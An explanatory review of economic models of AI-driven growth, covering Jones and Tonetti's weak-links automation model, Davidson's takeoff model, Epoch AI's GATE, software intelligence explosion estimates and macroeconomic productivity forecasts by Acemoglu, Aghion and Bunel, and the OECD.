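From 1950 to 2023, TFP in American private business grew by 1.2 per cent a year, and capital's share of income averaged 0.35. Jones and Tonetti calculate the baseline from labour productivity, which grew by 2.3 per cent a year after an adjustment for labour's share of income. Automation raises labour productivity by concentrating workers on fewer tasks. Machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. With σ at 0.3, automating 1 per cent of those tasks raises labour productivity by 1/(1 − σ), or 1.43 per cent, so automation added about 2.4 per cent a year. That leaves about −0.1 per cent for the baseline. Machines must then account for all TFP growth, which requires a lead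 of at least 3.6 points a year. In the five industries they also study, the minimum lead ranges from 3.2 points in agriculture to 9.5 in computers.

A baseline near zero suggests that people have hardly improved in 70 years apart from the effect of better education, which the official statistics already subtract. Jones and Tonetti say that a graduate without a computer would probably be only slightly better at inverting matrices or writing essays today than in 1950.

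The lead is a minimum because Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks firms automate use, on average, at least as much labour as the other tasks people still do. They defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

### Freezing automation in 1950

By one definition, automation contributed nothing to growth, because switching a task from a person to a machine produces no gain. Jones and Tonetti measure its contribution another way, by calculating what would have happened if machines had kept only the tasks they did in 1950 but had improved at them as fast as they actually did. They find that private business would have lost at least 87 per cent of its TFP growth up to 2023.

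The loss is so large because the machines' tasks would have become very cheap. Capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing, instead of rising to 42 per cent, and further improvements in machines would have affected only a tiny part of costs. The loss is 28 per cent in agriculture. Among industries where the calculation holds automation at its 1987 level, the loss is 20 per cent for computers and between 50 and 57 per cent for retail, software and motor vehicles. These figures are lower partly because the loss had less time to build up.

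The calculation assumes that inventors would have improved the old machines just as quickly. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research would probably have changed direction. If inventors had turned to making people more productive at their remaining tasks, the loss would have been smaller.

The result suggests that, over time, improving AI at tasks it already does will matter less than extending it to new ones. The strength of this evidence depends on the estimated pace of past automation.

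### ChatGPT as historian

No official statistic measures the share of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti estimated it using ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches for sources and writes reports. They had considered hiring research assistants to work through the history of each industry. The tool listed 100 to 150 essential tasks for each industry, then estimated how far firms had automated each task in different years. The estimated average for private business rises from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023.

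Jones and Tonetti describe this as a "heroic measurement", and in January 2026 Jones and Tonetti called it the key "weak link" in their results. They also tested how much depends on it:

| Private business, 1950–2023 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline growth per year, at most | 0.4% | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Machines' lead per year, at least | 2.2 points | 3.6 points | 6.2 points | 0.1 points |
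| TFP growth lost by freezing automation, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | not reported |

If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the machines' lead almost disappears. The paper gives no figure for lost growth in that case, but with a lead of 0.1 points the same method gives a loss of at least about 3 per cent. Since this is a minimum, automation might still have mattered a great deal, but the data would no longer show it. The automation rate and σ affect the lead only through the rate divided by 1 − σ, so halving the rate at σ = 0.3 changes the lead more than lowering σ to zero would.

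An error of this size is possible. The instructions limited ChatGPT to tasks that already existed in 1950, so the list omits newer work that people do, such as repairing computers. Jones and Tonetti treat such work as a new way of doing an old task, but leaving it out may make automation look faster than it was.

The main result has also changed between versions. In slides from January 2026, with σ at 0.5, Jones and Tonetti put the loss at 134 per cent of TFP growth, so productivity would have fallen. Halving the automation rate reduced the loss to 45 per cent. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, attributes "around half" of past growth to automation.

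### If machines became infinitely good at some tasks

Jones and Tonetti next consider an extreme case. Machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by the factor

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

When σ is 0.5, tasks again behave like successive stages of a project, so removing a third of the total time makes the project go 1.5 times as fast.

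The first example is software, which makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP. The second is all cognitive work, which is assumed to earn half of labour income, or a third of GDP. The last column shows the gain from automating cognitive work if the money saved could also be moved to the remaining tasks.

| σ | Software (s = 2%) | All cognitive work (s = 1/3) | All cognitive work, savings moved |
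|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% | +78% |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% | +125% |
| 0.75 | +6% | +238% | +406% |

Jones and Tonetti give a gain of 18 per cent, where the formula gives 19. Spread over a decade, an 18 per cent gain would add about 1.7 points a year to growth, which would then return to its old rate. These examples leave out any effect on research.

The last column uses 1/(1 − σ), the exponent from Benjamin Jones's ceiling for a laboratory with a fixed budget. This is larger than σ/(1 − σ) by 1 because the laboratory can spend the money it saves on its other tasks, which multiplies spending on them by 1/(1 − s). Jones and Tonetti instead hold the output of all other tasks constant, so the people and equipment that AI replaces produce nothing elsewhere.

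This makes little difference for software, because its share is small. It matters more for cognitive work, because workers who earn half of all pay would be free to do something else. If they did the remaining human tasks as well as the people already doing them, labour on those tasks would double. With σ at 0.3, output would rise by about 48 per cent, even without more machines. Few accountants would quickly become good electricians, so the gain in the first years would probably be closer to 18 per cent.

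### Two simulations of the future

The forward model adds an idea production function in which ideas get harder to find at the economy-wide rate (β = 3). New ideas improve machines a lot and people slightly. As machines improve, firms give them more tasks. That raises output, a fixed share of which pays for research, so automation leads to more ideas, which lead to further automation.

In the first simulation, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would be with constant growth.

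Jones and Tonetti run this simulation with three assumptions about the share of tasks that people keep. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes. If people always keep 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 per cent, the rate at which people improve. In the baseline case, the human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. The three paths are almost identical for the next 75 years, so the forecast for this century barely depends on whether some tasks will always need people.

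In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, where their lead was 9.5 points a year. Growth exceeds 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The simulation starts in 2020, and growth immediately jumps to 4.2 per cent. The real economy did not make that jump, so if it is still to come, the explosion would also come later.

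Whether growth explodes in the baseline case depends on the strength of the feedback, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. It is approximately

Φ = (people's improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output

If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, income per person grows in the long run at Φ × n/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. Φ is about 2 in the computer case and 0.95 for private business. With population growth of 1 per cent, the private business value gives long-run growth of 19 per cent a year, although the economy approaches that rate extremely slowly.

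Because Φ is so close to 1, the long-run forecast is very sensitive to the inputs. If the automation rate were half of ChatGPT's estimate and nothing else in the formula changed, Φ would be about 0.57 and long-run growth only 1.3 per cent, below today's rate. In the January version, with σ at 0.5, Φ was 1.4 and growth in the baseline case exploded. The forecast for the next few decades changed much less between versions. Income in 2060 was 19 per cent above trend in the January version and 13 per cent above in the March version.

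In slides from May 2026, Charles Jones presents a faster version of the fast case, which he calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", with growth reaching 13 per cent. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical blog post, dates that growth rate to 2040 and gives σ as 0.2 in the version it discusses.

### Research as a slice of output

In the forward model, laboratories make ideas out of final output, so research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy. When machines do 81 per cent of the tasks in the economy, they also do 81 per cent of the tasks in research. This lets Jones and Tonetti describe all automation with a single process, but the model cannot represent a case in which AI takes over programming and data analysis in laboratories while nurses and electricians still do most of their work by hand. The models of Benjamin Jones and of Davidson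 and colleagues give research its own automation share.

The long-run result depends heavily on this assumption. In the private business case, a 1 per cent increase in ideas makes machines 4.13 per cent more productive. If machines did all research, research effort would also rise by 4.13 per cent. When β is 3, a 3 per cent rise is enough to keep ideas growing at a constant rate, so progress would accelerate. Starting from today's pace, with research machines growing by 3 per cent a year in line with output, ideas would reach infinity after about 43 years, whereas in the paper's baseline case with the same parameters they never do.

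In earlier models with the same β, automating research alone could not cause an explosion. Ideas in those models increase the number of research machines only in proportion to output and do not make each machine better.

The first decades would be slow even with fully automated research, unless the switch to AI gave research a large initial boost. In the 43-year example, ideas grow by 1 per cent a year at the start and by only 2.6 per cent a year after 20 years. The example requires machines to do every research task, including experiments. If people kept a tenth of their present tasks, the acceleration would eventually fade. The figure of 4.13 comes from ChatGPT's automation rate. At half that rate, machines would improve too slowly for automated research to cause an explosion on its own.

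The assumption about research is therefore a weak basis for expecting slow growth after mid-century. It matters less for the forecast of the next 20 years, which depends mainly on how soon AI can do most research tasks and how large the initial boost is.

### Criticism and Charles Jones's own view

Bayesian Investor objects mainly to the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may be needed for several decades to help a patient with dementia through the night, rewire a renovated building or run a kindergarten class. The blogger expects AI and general-purpose robots to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and expects growth to reach at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. The blogger also points out that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, before recent AI could have much effect on them.

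That is a fair objection to extending the old trend, but the 2030 date is itself a forecast about robots. The post also argues that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. But σ would still matter, because slowly improving tasks limit output even when machines do them, and the author expects such limits after 2030, for example in energy.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to the importance economists give to weak links. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's abilities are growing explosively, but consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They propose 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline, which lies between the growth rates in the two simulations.

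Charles Jones also expects something between the extremes. *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones 2026), the Chinese translation of the published essay "A.I. and Our Economic Future", describes one future in which AI greatly accelerates growth over the next 25 to 30 years and another in which growth continues as usual. Electricity, engines and computers did not raise American growth above 2 per cent, perhaps because each new technology only kept growth from slowing. AI could be the next such technology. But if it eventually removes nearly all the weak links, growth could exceed 5 per cent a year. Jones stresses that this is speculative and probably wrong in many respects. Anthropic approached Jones about a job after the essay was finished, and Jones has been a paid employee there since 30 June 2026.

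Despite the slow growth in the simulation, Jones predicts in the May slides that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. The harms could arrive before the benefits. Large gains require AI to strengthen almost every link in the chain, but Jones argues in the essay that damage to a single link can be very harmful. Someone could misuse an AI system with superhuman programming skills to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI automates the rest of the economy.

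## Simulations driven by computing power

Jones and Tonetti project the pace of past automation into the future. AI forecasters more often start from the computing power behind AI. They estimate how much computing power developers will have, how many tasks it will allow AI to do, and how much the resulting research and output will add to it. Their common measure is effective compute, the number of operations chips perform multiplied by software efficiency.

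### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson, who later co-wrote the 2026 network model, published an early model of this kind in 2023. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out its feedback loop. Developers use part of their effective compute to train AI, and the size of the largest training run determines what share of tasks AI can do. They use the rest to run AI workers. Three CES production functions combine these workers with people and physical capital to produce goods and services, chip research and software research. More output pays for more chips, and the two kinds of research make chips and software more efficient. This raises effective compute, so developers train a larger model and AI takes over more tasks.

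Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* measures a takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms could profitably make the change within a year if they gave it priority. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does the automated tasks. The report weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. Cognitive tasks include the thinking in manual jobs, such as a plumber's choice of how to fix a leak.

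Because goods and research have separate production functions, the elasticity of substitution (σ) can differ between them. Physical capital is a strong bottleneck in goods production, since thinking cannot replace the materials in a house. Davidson calculates that with capital and technology fixed, unlimited cognitive labour would raise GDP only about fourfold. If cognitive labour accounts for 50 to 60 per cent of output, this limit implies a σ of 0.6 to 0.67 between cognitive labour and physical inputs. Software research needs few physical inputs apart from chips, so there is less reason to expect this bottleneck there. Davidson therefore distinguishes a takeoff in AI's capabilities from a takeoff in its economic impact, which could come later or more slowly.

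The elasticity of substitution (σ) between research tasks affects the length of the takeoff because it determines how much AI speeds up research before AI can do all the tasks. A calculation much simpler than Davidson's simulation shows the size of the effect. It assumes that researchers without AI would need ten years to raise the automated share of research from 20 to 100 per cent. It also assumes that each further percentage point requires the same proportional increase in effective compute, that AI labour is unlimited in the tasks AI can do, and that people move to the remaining tasks.

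| σ between research tasks | Research speed at 20% automation | At 50% | At 80% | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.25 | 2 | 5 | 4.0 years |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 10 | 3.0 years |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 4 | 25 | 2.1 years |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 32 | 3,125 | 0.5 years |

A lower σ makes the takeoff several times as long. All the times would be longer if ideas became harder to find or if AI labour were scarce. But in every row people eventually have no research tasks left. For AI to remain a complement to human researchers, σ must be below 1 and the automation share must stay below 100 per cent. Davidson's model assumes that large enough training runs produce AI that can do every cognitive task, so a lower σ only lengthens the time for which people are needed.

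### What has happened to the 2023 forecast

Davidson ran the model many times with randomly drawn values for its uncertain inputs. The median date for AI that could automate all cognitive labour was 2045, and the median takeoff lasted 3.6 years, counting only runs in which full automation came before 2100. Those dates depend on a high estimate of the computation needed to train such an AI. According to *GATE* (2025), a paper by the research group Epoch AI, Davidson's median estimate was 10^36 operations, about a trillion times as many as a human brain performs in 30 years.

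The model also includes a date at which investors "wake up" to the economic potential of AI and raise their spending. This has already happened, and OpenAI's Stargate project alone is a $500 billion commitment. AI's share of Anthropic's research work was 26 per cent in August 2026. That is above Davidson's 20 per cent threshold, but the threshold covers cognitive work in producing goods and services across the economy, not one company's research. If the 3.6 years were counted from that month for AI research alone, they would end in early 2030.

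A median of 2045 therefore looks late, at least for AI research. The length of the takeoff is harder to judge, because it depends on how much partly automated research speeds up the rest.

### Digital workers in GATE

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) adds an investment decision to Davidson's approach. An imaginary planner divides world output among consumption, chips, research and other capital to maximize the value people get from consumption over time.

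The model ranks tasks from easiest to hardest. Automation begins once effective training compute passes a threshold, and each further tenfold increase automates an equal share of tasks until none remain. If the threshold were a millionth of the compute needed for full automation, for example, each tenfold increase would automate about a sixth of the tasks. Developers can make up for a smaller training run by letting an AI system compute for longer when it works on a task. By default, a hundredfold increase in this runtime compute has the same effect as a tenfold increase in training compute, up to a limit.

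Once AI can do a task, the number of "digital workers" in it equals the computing power assigned to the task divided by the amount one worker needs. That amount ranges from 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest. Epoch AI roughly estimates that in early 2025 the world could devote about 10^28 operations a year to running AI. If all of it went to one task, it would supply ten trillion digital workers for the easiest but only 10,000 for the hardest. The human labour force is about 3.6 billion, so AI that could do every task would still need far more computing power to replace everyone.

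Within an automated task, digital workers and people are perfect substitutes, so the labor on that task is the sum of the two. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is about 0.61 by default. Epoch AI chose this value from the middle of a range of economy-wide estimates, 0.45 to 0.87. Such estimates are better read as upper bounds on σ between tasks, so the default probably makes bottlenecks too weak.

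### Why partial automation produces such fast growth

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that GATE, run with its default values, can produce annual growth above 20 per cent when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks. Growth passes 30 per cent when AI has automated about 50 to 70 per cent of tasks. These rates seem hard to reconcile with a σ below 1, which should make the remaining human tasks a bottleneck.

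The speed of automation explains this. The next table shows the most that output can rise at each level of automation, calculated from GATE's production function. The calculation compares an economy with unlimited digital workers in the automated tasks to one where people do every task, holding other capital constant.

| Share of labour tasks automated | σ = 0.61, workers change tasks | σ = 0.61, workers cannot change tasks | σ = 0.3, workers change tasks | σ = 0.3, workers cannot change tasks |
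|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 3.1 times | 2 times | 1.9 times | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 45 times | 10 times | 8.5 times | 1.9 times |

At the default σ, automating 30 per cent of tasks can raise output by at most 80 per cent before people build more capital. This adds about 20 percentage points to annual growth if the automation takes three years, and about 2 if it takes thirty. GATE's growth rates therefore depend as much on how fast the planner builds computing power as on how well tasks substitute for each other.

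The planner builds up AI extremely fast. In the default run, it invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, roughly a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but acknowledge that investors may see something the model leaves out. They consider the model's growth rate of 23 per cent for 2027 extremely unlikely.

### Sensitivity to stronger bottlenecks

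Potlogea and Ho report that bottlenecks much stricter than the default usually fail to prevent a large acceleration within the first five years. They also tried three changes at once. The planner treated research spending as only a tenth as effective as it was, to imitate firms that capture only part of the benefit of their discoveries. Investors saw a 50 per cent chance that automation would stop at 30 per cent of tasks. Finally, workers who lost a task to AI could not move to another. With all three changes, annual growth was 12 per cent when AI had automated 40 per cent of tasks, and still passed 30 per cent at around full automation.

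Neither test makes AI a lasting complement. Investors in the second test fear that automation will stop at 30 per cent, but it never does. Epoch AI's launch post for *GATE* (2025) states that every task eventually becomes automatable with enough computing power and innovation. To test a permanent limit, a user would have to lower the final automation share. As the table shows, if AI could never do more than half of the tasks and σ were 0.3, output could at most roughly double without added capital, however many chips the world built.

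That test would matter more than a further cut in σ, which would only delay the gains.

### Research in GATE does not use the task model

GATE models chip and software research with the idea production function, but with money rather than researchers as the input. It does not apply its automation rule to research.

The exponent on spending, λ, is 0.14 by default, which Epoch AI obtained by multiplying two numbers. The first, 0.4, measures how strongly progress responds to research labour and comes from data on a chess program. The second, 0.35, measures how much research labour extra money buys. With λ at 0.14, ten times the spending makes progress only 1.4 times as fast.

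The second number makes sense when laboratories compete for a limited supply of trained people. It makes less sense once a laboratory can buy AI researchers, because their supply grows with the supply of chips. If research labour rose in proportion to spending, λ would be 0.4 and ten times the spending would make progress 2.5 times as fast. The returns to research spending would rise from 1.8 to 5.2 for chips and from 0.44 to 1.25 for software, which would put software above the threshold of 1 for accelerating progress.

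In GATE, the exponent λ plays the same role as σ between research tasks in other models. A low λ keeps human researchers scarce even after AI can do every task in the rest of the economy. Users can change λ, and the paper suggests lowering it to represent human bottlenecks in research. But λ does not rise automatically when AI improves.

GATE also holds all technology outside AI constant, so AI never speeds up medicine or materials science. The model's rapid growth comes from adding digital workers to production. The paper acknowledges that its projections may be too low because they leave out AI's effect on research in general, the mechanism economists have discussed most. GATE therefore gives little evidence about whether AI can replace scientists, but it is useful for showing how investment affects the pace of automation. Epoch AI describes the results as conditional on the model's assumptions,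 not as its own forecasts.

### What the reviewers objected to

The economist Ben Golub and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt reviewed GATE at length for Epoch AI. Golub's main objection is that the model holds σ constant, even though the way people and AI complement each other changes as AI improves. An AI system that does routine work for an experienced professional makes that person more valuable, but a better system might supervise or replace the same person. Golub thought that letting σ vary could alter many of the model's qualitative results.

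Golub also wanted more discussion of new tasks, such as taking part in trials of drugs that AI has developed, which could keep the automation share below 100 per cent. Golub also objected to the idea that the economy accumulates digital workers, arguing that it accumulates chips and algorithms, and that firms switch AI workers on and off as needed. This objection concerns interpretation and would not change the model's growth rates.

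Greenblatt made the opposite objection, that GATE is too conservative. In GATE, better AI automates more tasks and adds more workers, but those workers never think better than people. The model also leaves out the computing power that laboratories use for experiments, which Greenblatt believed was larger than the amount used for training or for useful work. Greenblatt thought the most likely takeoff was much more aggressive than even GATE's 95th-percentile scenario.

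The two reviews help explain why the model can seem both too fast and too slow. Its investment decisions make the early years implausibly fast, and its treatment of research rules out much of the later acceleration that AI forecasters expect.

### How large a software explosion could be

Forecasters who expect AI to automate its own development usually model that development separately from the economy. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from the moment when AI can do all AI research. They suppose that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and that each system is as capable as a human researcher but thinks 30 times as fast. Research labour therefore rises 900-fold, while the stock of chips stays the same.

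Research also needs computing power for experiments, so progress speeds up by less than 900 times. Davidson and Houlden combine thinking and computing power in a Cobb-Douglas function, so σ is 1. The exponent on thinking, α, has a median of 0.5, so effort rises by a factor of 30, the square root of 900. Allowing for duplicated work among the 30 copies reduces this to a speed-up of about 15. Surveys of AI researchers suggest speed-ups of 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden choose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems will already have made some of the easier improvements.

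The outcome depends on the returns to research, r. The estimate of r starts at 1.4, based on computer vision. It doubles to 2.8 because better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper, and improvements made after the main training run raise it to about 4. It then falls to 3 because the supply of computing for experiments is fixed, to 1.7 because there are no larger machines on which to discover new algorithms, and to 1.2 because of the improvements researchers will already have made by 2030. The final range is 0.4 to 3.6. Since several adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.2 and the critical value of 1, the data do not settle whether progress would accelerate.

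The model also assumes that software has a limit, between 6 and 16 years of recent AI progress away. As software approaches it, r falls steadily to zero. From random draws of all these inputs, Davidson and Houlden obtain the following probabilities:

| AI progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

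They trust these figures to one digit at most, so the chances for a single year are roughly 60 and 20 per cent. In a second version, AI speeds up research gradually before it can do all of it. This version gives 59 and 32 per cent, mainly because it starts with a higher r and more room for improvement.

In the median case, most of this progress comes from the initial jump rather than from AI improving itself. The value of r starts at 1.2 and falls below 1 once software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limit, by which point the pace has risen by only about 15 per cent. If software progress stayed eight times as fast for a year, it would produce four years of overall AI progress, since software accounts for about half of that progress. With the median inputs, the model produces about three years because later improvements become harder.

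### The assumptions that remove people

Davidson and Houlden assume that people no longer slow research at all, not even by pausing it to understand new systems, check their safety or assess legal risks. This assumption would have to change for AI to remain a complement, but none of their published variants changes it.

Its importance can be estimated with their 900-fold increase in AI labour. Suppose σ between thinking tasks is 0.5, people keep 20 per cent of the tasks and all the researchers move to those. Total useful thinking then rises about 25-fold instead of 900-fold. With α at 0.5, research effort rises fivefold instead of thirtyfold, and better AI can hardly increase it further. If people keep 5 per cent, effort rises 17-fold and cannot rise more than 20-fold.

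The σ between thinking and compute also matters. If the two start with equal shares of research cost, the 900-fold increase in thinking raises effort 30-fold at a σ of 1, eightfold at 0.8 and only twofold at 0.5. At 0.5, further thinking adds almost nothing, so the feedback disappears. Davidson and Houlden call their choice of 1 an important assumption, and the statistical estimates in a later section are directly relevant to it.

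Their central forecast is less extreme than some others. They give about a 20 per cent chance that software progress will outpace the median forecast of AI 2027, a scenario in which AI makes roughly six years of progress in eight months.

### Coding and research judgement

The AI Futures Project has since replaced the models it used in AI 2027 with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model treats coding and research taste as separate abilities, whereas Davidson and Houlden automate them together. Research taste is the judgement to choose promising experiments and learn the right lessons from them.

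AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the model's coding milestone, the Automated Coder, as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute this requires. As effective compute increases, AI can complete longer coding tasks, until it can do all of them.

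Faster coding lets a laboratory run more experiments, but only if it has enough chips. The model combines coding labour and compute in a CES function, and compute becomes the main constraint once coding is fast. Research taste enters separately, by raising the value of each experiment. The forecasters use AI's progress on various other measures to estimate how quickly its research taste improves.

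An AI system can therefore replace every programmer and still complement the people who decide what to program. Earlier estimates from AI 2027 put the speed-up in AI research at 5 times for a superhuman coder and 417 times for a superhuman researcher. Most of the predicted acceleration came from abilities other than coding, which suggests that deciding what to program matters a great deal.

For AI to remain a complement, its research taste would have to improve more slowly than the model assumes. If AI's taste stayed below that of the best people, those people would continue to choose the experiments, and compute would soon limit the gains from cheaper coding. The model instead lets taste rise far beyond the human range. A person three standard deviations above the median has ideas about 3.7 times as valuable as the median person's, and the model extends this pattern, so that ideas at nine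 standard deviations are about 50 times as valuable. No human researcher is that far above the median, so data on people cannot confirm that the pattern holds there.

The new model forecasts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, in large part because it forecasts smaller gains in research speed from partial automation. Several assumptions changed at once, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the benefit from AI as a complement strongly affects when AI becomes a substitute.

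Later evidence moved the forecast in the other direction, and in the first quarter of 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, changed the median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts slightly again later that year. These dates are for coding, and AI research would still depend on human judgement after coding was automated, until AI's research taste caught up.

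## Macroeconomic estimates that leave research out

Central banks, the OECD and many academic economists expect much less from AI than the simulations driven by computing power predict. In most of their estimates, AI adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth over a decade. The estimates start from the time AI saves on particular tasks and add up the savings across the economy. Nearly all of them count only savings in the production of goods and services, so they leave out any effect AI has on the discovery of new ideas.

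### Four numbers multiplied together

One of the lowest estimates comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which first circulated in 2024. It relies on Hulten's theorem: a small improvement in one activity raises total factor productivity (TFP) by the size of the improvement times the activity's share of GDP. If tasks worth 5 per cent of GDP become 10 per cent cheaper, for example, TFP rises by 0.5 per cent. Applied to AI, the theorem gives

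TFP gain = exposed share of GDP × profitable share × labour saving × labour's share of cost

Acemoglu takes the exposed share from a study by Eloundou and colleagues, who judged whether AI could significantly speed up each task in an American database of occupations. Such tasks make up 19.9 per cent of GDP. The profitable share comes from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, who found that American firms would save money by using it in only 23 per cent of the suitable tasks. Multiplying the two shares gives Acemoglu's estimate that AI will affect 4.6 per cent of GDP within ten years.

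In two experiments, AI raised the productivity of customer-service staff by 14 per cent and of professional writers by 40 per cent. Acemoglu takes the average, 27 per cent, as the saving in labour cost. Labour makes up 57 per cent of the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by 15.4 per cent. The gain in TFP is 15.4 per cent of 4.6 per cent, or 0.7 per cent over ten years, which is 0.07 percentage points a year.

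Acemoglu then lowers the ten-year figure to at most 0.55 per cent, because the early experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn. Later uses of AI will include tasks where a good decision depends on context, and the savings there are likely to be smaller.

### Ten times the gain from the same formula

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, keep the formula and change three of its inputs. For exposure, they prefer a study based on the abilities a job requires rather than its individual tasks, which finds about 60 per cent of American work exposed. They also point out that the 23 per cent figure is based on AI never getting cheaper. If computing costs keep falling by 22 per cent a year, AI becomes profitable in about half of the exposed tasks within ten years. They also include an experiment in which programmers gained 56 per cent, which raises the average saving to 40 per cent.

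| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of cost | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

The change in exposure alone triples the result. With the lowest and highest inputs they consider plausible, Aghion and Bunel get between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year. They check their estimates against earlier technologies. Labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 points when electricity spread through European industry in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the American computer boom after 1995.

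None of these figures depends on σ, because Hulten's theorem describes small changes, for which σ makes no difference. σ hardly matters even for Aghion and Bunel's larger cost savings. An exact CES calculation with their inputs gives a TFP gain of 7.6 per cent with σ at 0.3 and 8.9 per cent with σ at 2. If the same tasks became a hundred times cheaper, TFP would rise by 62 per cent with σ at 0.3 and about thirtyfold with σ at 2. So a modest forecast of this kind is not evidence that AI and people are complements.

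The formula also has a maximum, so it cannot produce explosive growth however capable AI becomes. If AI could do every task at no labour cost, the product of the four numbers would be 57 per cent, or 5.7 percentage points a year over ten years.

### Estimates from 2024 to 2026

The OECD's economists use a similar method for each industry and then combine the industries. *Miracle or Myth* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) applied it to the United States, and *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) extended it to six other countries. The economists assume that AI improves performance by 30 per cent in the tasks it affects. Between 50 and 80 per cent of tasks are exposed to AI in finance, computing services and similar industries, but only 10 to 30 per cent in farming, mining and construction. They base adoption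 on how fast electricity, computers and mobile phones spread, which implies that 30 to 60 per cent of American firms will use AI in their core business by 2034. An industry with 60 per cent exposure and 50 per cent adoption would gain 0.6 × 0.5 × 30, or 9 per cent, over a decade.

Part of the difference from Acemoglu comes from how the OECD economists interpret the 30 per cent. They treat it as a saving in all costs, since a worker who finishes sooner also frees a desk and a computer. They therefore leave out the factor of 57 per cent, which raises the result by three quarters. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), the group's latest paper, covers 65 American industries.

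Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combines Acemoglu's framework with a historical pattern of adoption. Haskel and Corrado extrapolate from investment in software, software research, data and other intangible assets rather than adding up tasks. MS2Discovery's announcement of a talk by Haskel, *Distinguished Visiting Speaker AI as an innovation*, gives their central estimate. Cunningham's survey of forecasts, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), includes the International Monetary Fund's figure for Europe.

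| Estimate | Region | Added growth per year, in percentage points | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | United States | 0.07 | TFP |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | United States | 0.15 | TFP |
| IMF, in Cunningham | Europe | 0.2 | productivity |
| *Miracle or Myth* | United States | 0.25–0.6 | TFP |
| Aghion and Bunel | advanced economies | 0.68 | TFP |
| Filippucci and colleagues (2026) | United States | up to 0.9 | TFP |
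| Filippucci and colleagues (2025) | United States, United Kingdom | 0.4–1.3 | labour productivity |
| Filippucci and colleagues (2025) | Italy, Japan | 0.2–0.8 | labour productivity |
| Haskel and Corrado | United States | up to 1 | labour productivity |

Gains in labour productivity are about one and a half times as large as gains in TFP, because higher productivity leads firms to invest more. The top of the OECD's 2025 range, 1.3 points, therefore corresponds to about 0.9 points of TFP.

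### Why research is missing

In a sentence quoted by Agrawal and colleagues, Acemoglu sets research aside because large-scale advances in science "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame". The forum post *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that one sentence is not enough in a paper about AI's effect on the whole economy.

Aghion and Bunel leave research out because they consider AI's effect on it too hard to quantify. For example, AI has proposed millions of new materials, but people still have to test them in a laboratory. They expect AI to help produce ideas, so they say their estimate may be a lower bound. The Penn Wharton Budget Model excludes new products and quality improvements, and warns readers to treat its projections with caution. The IMF's economists look only five years ahead because their framework does not capture longer-term transformation.

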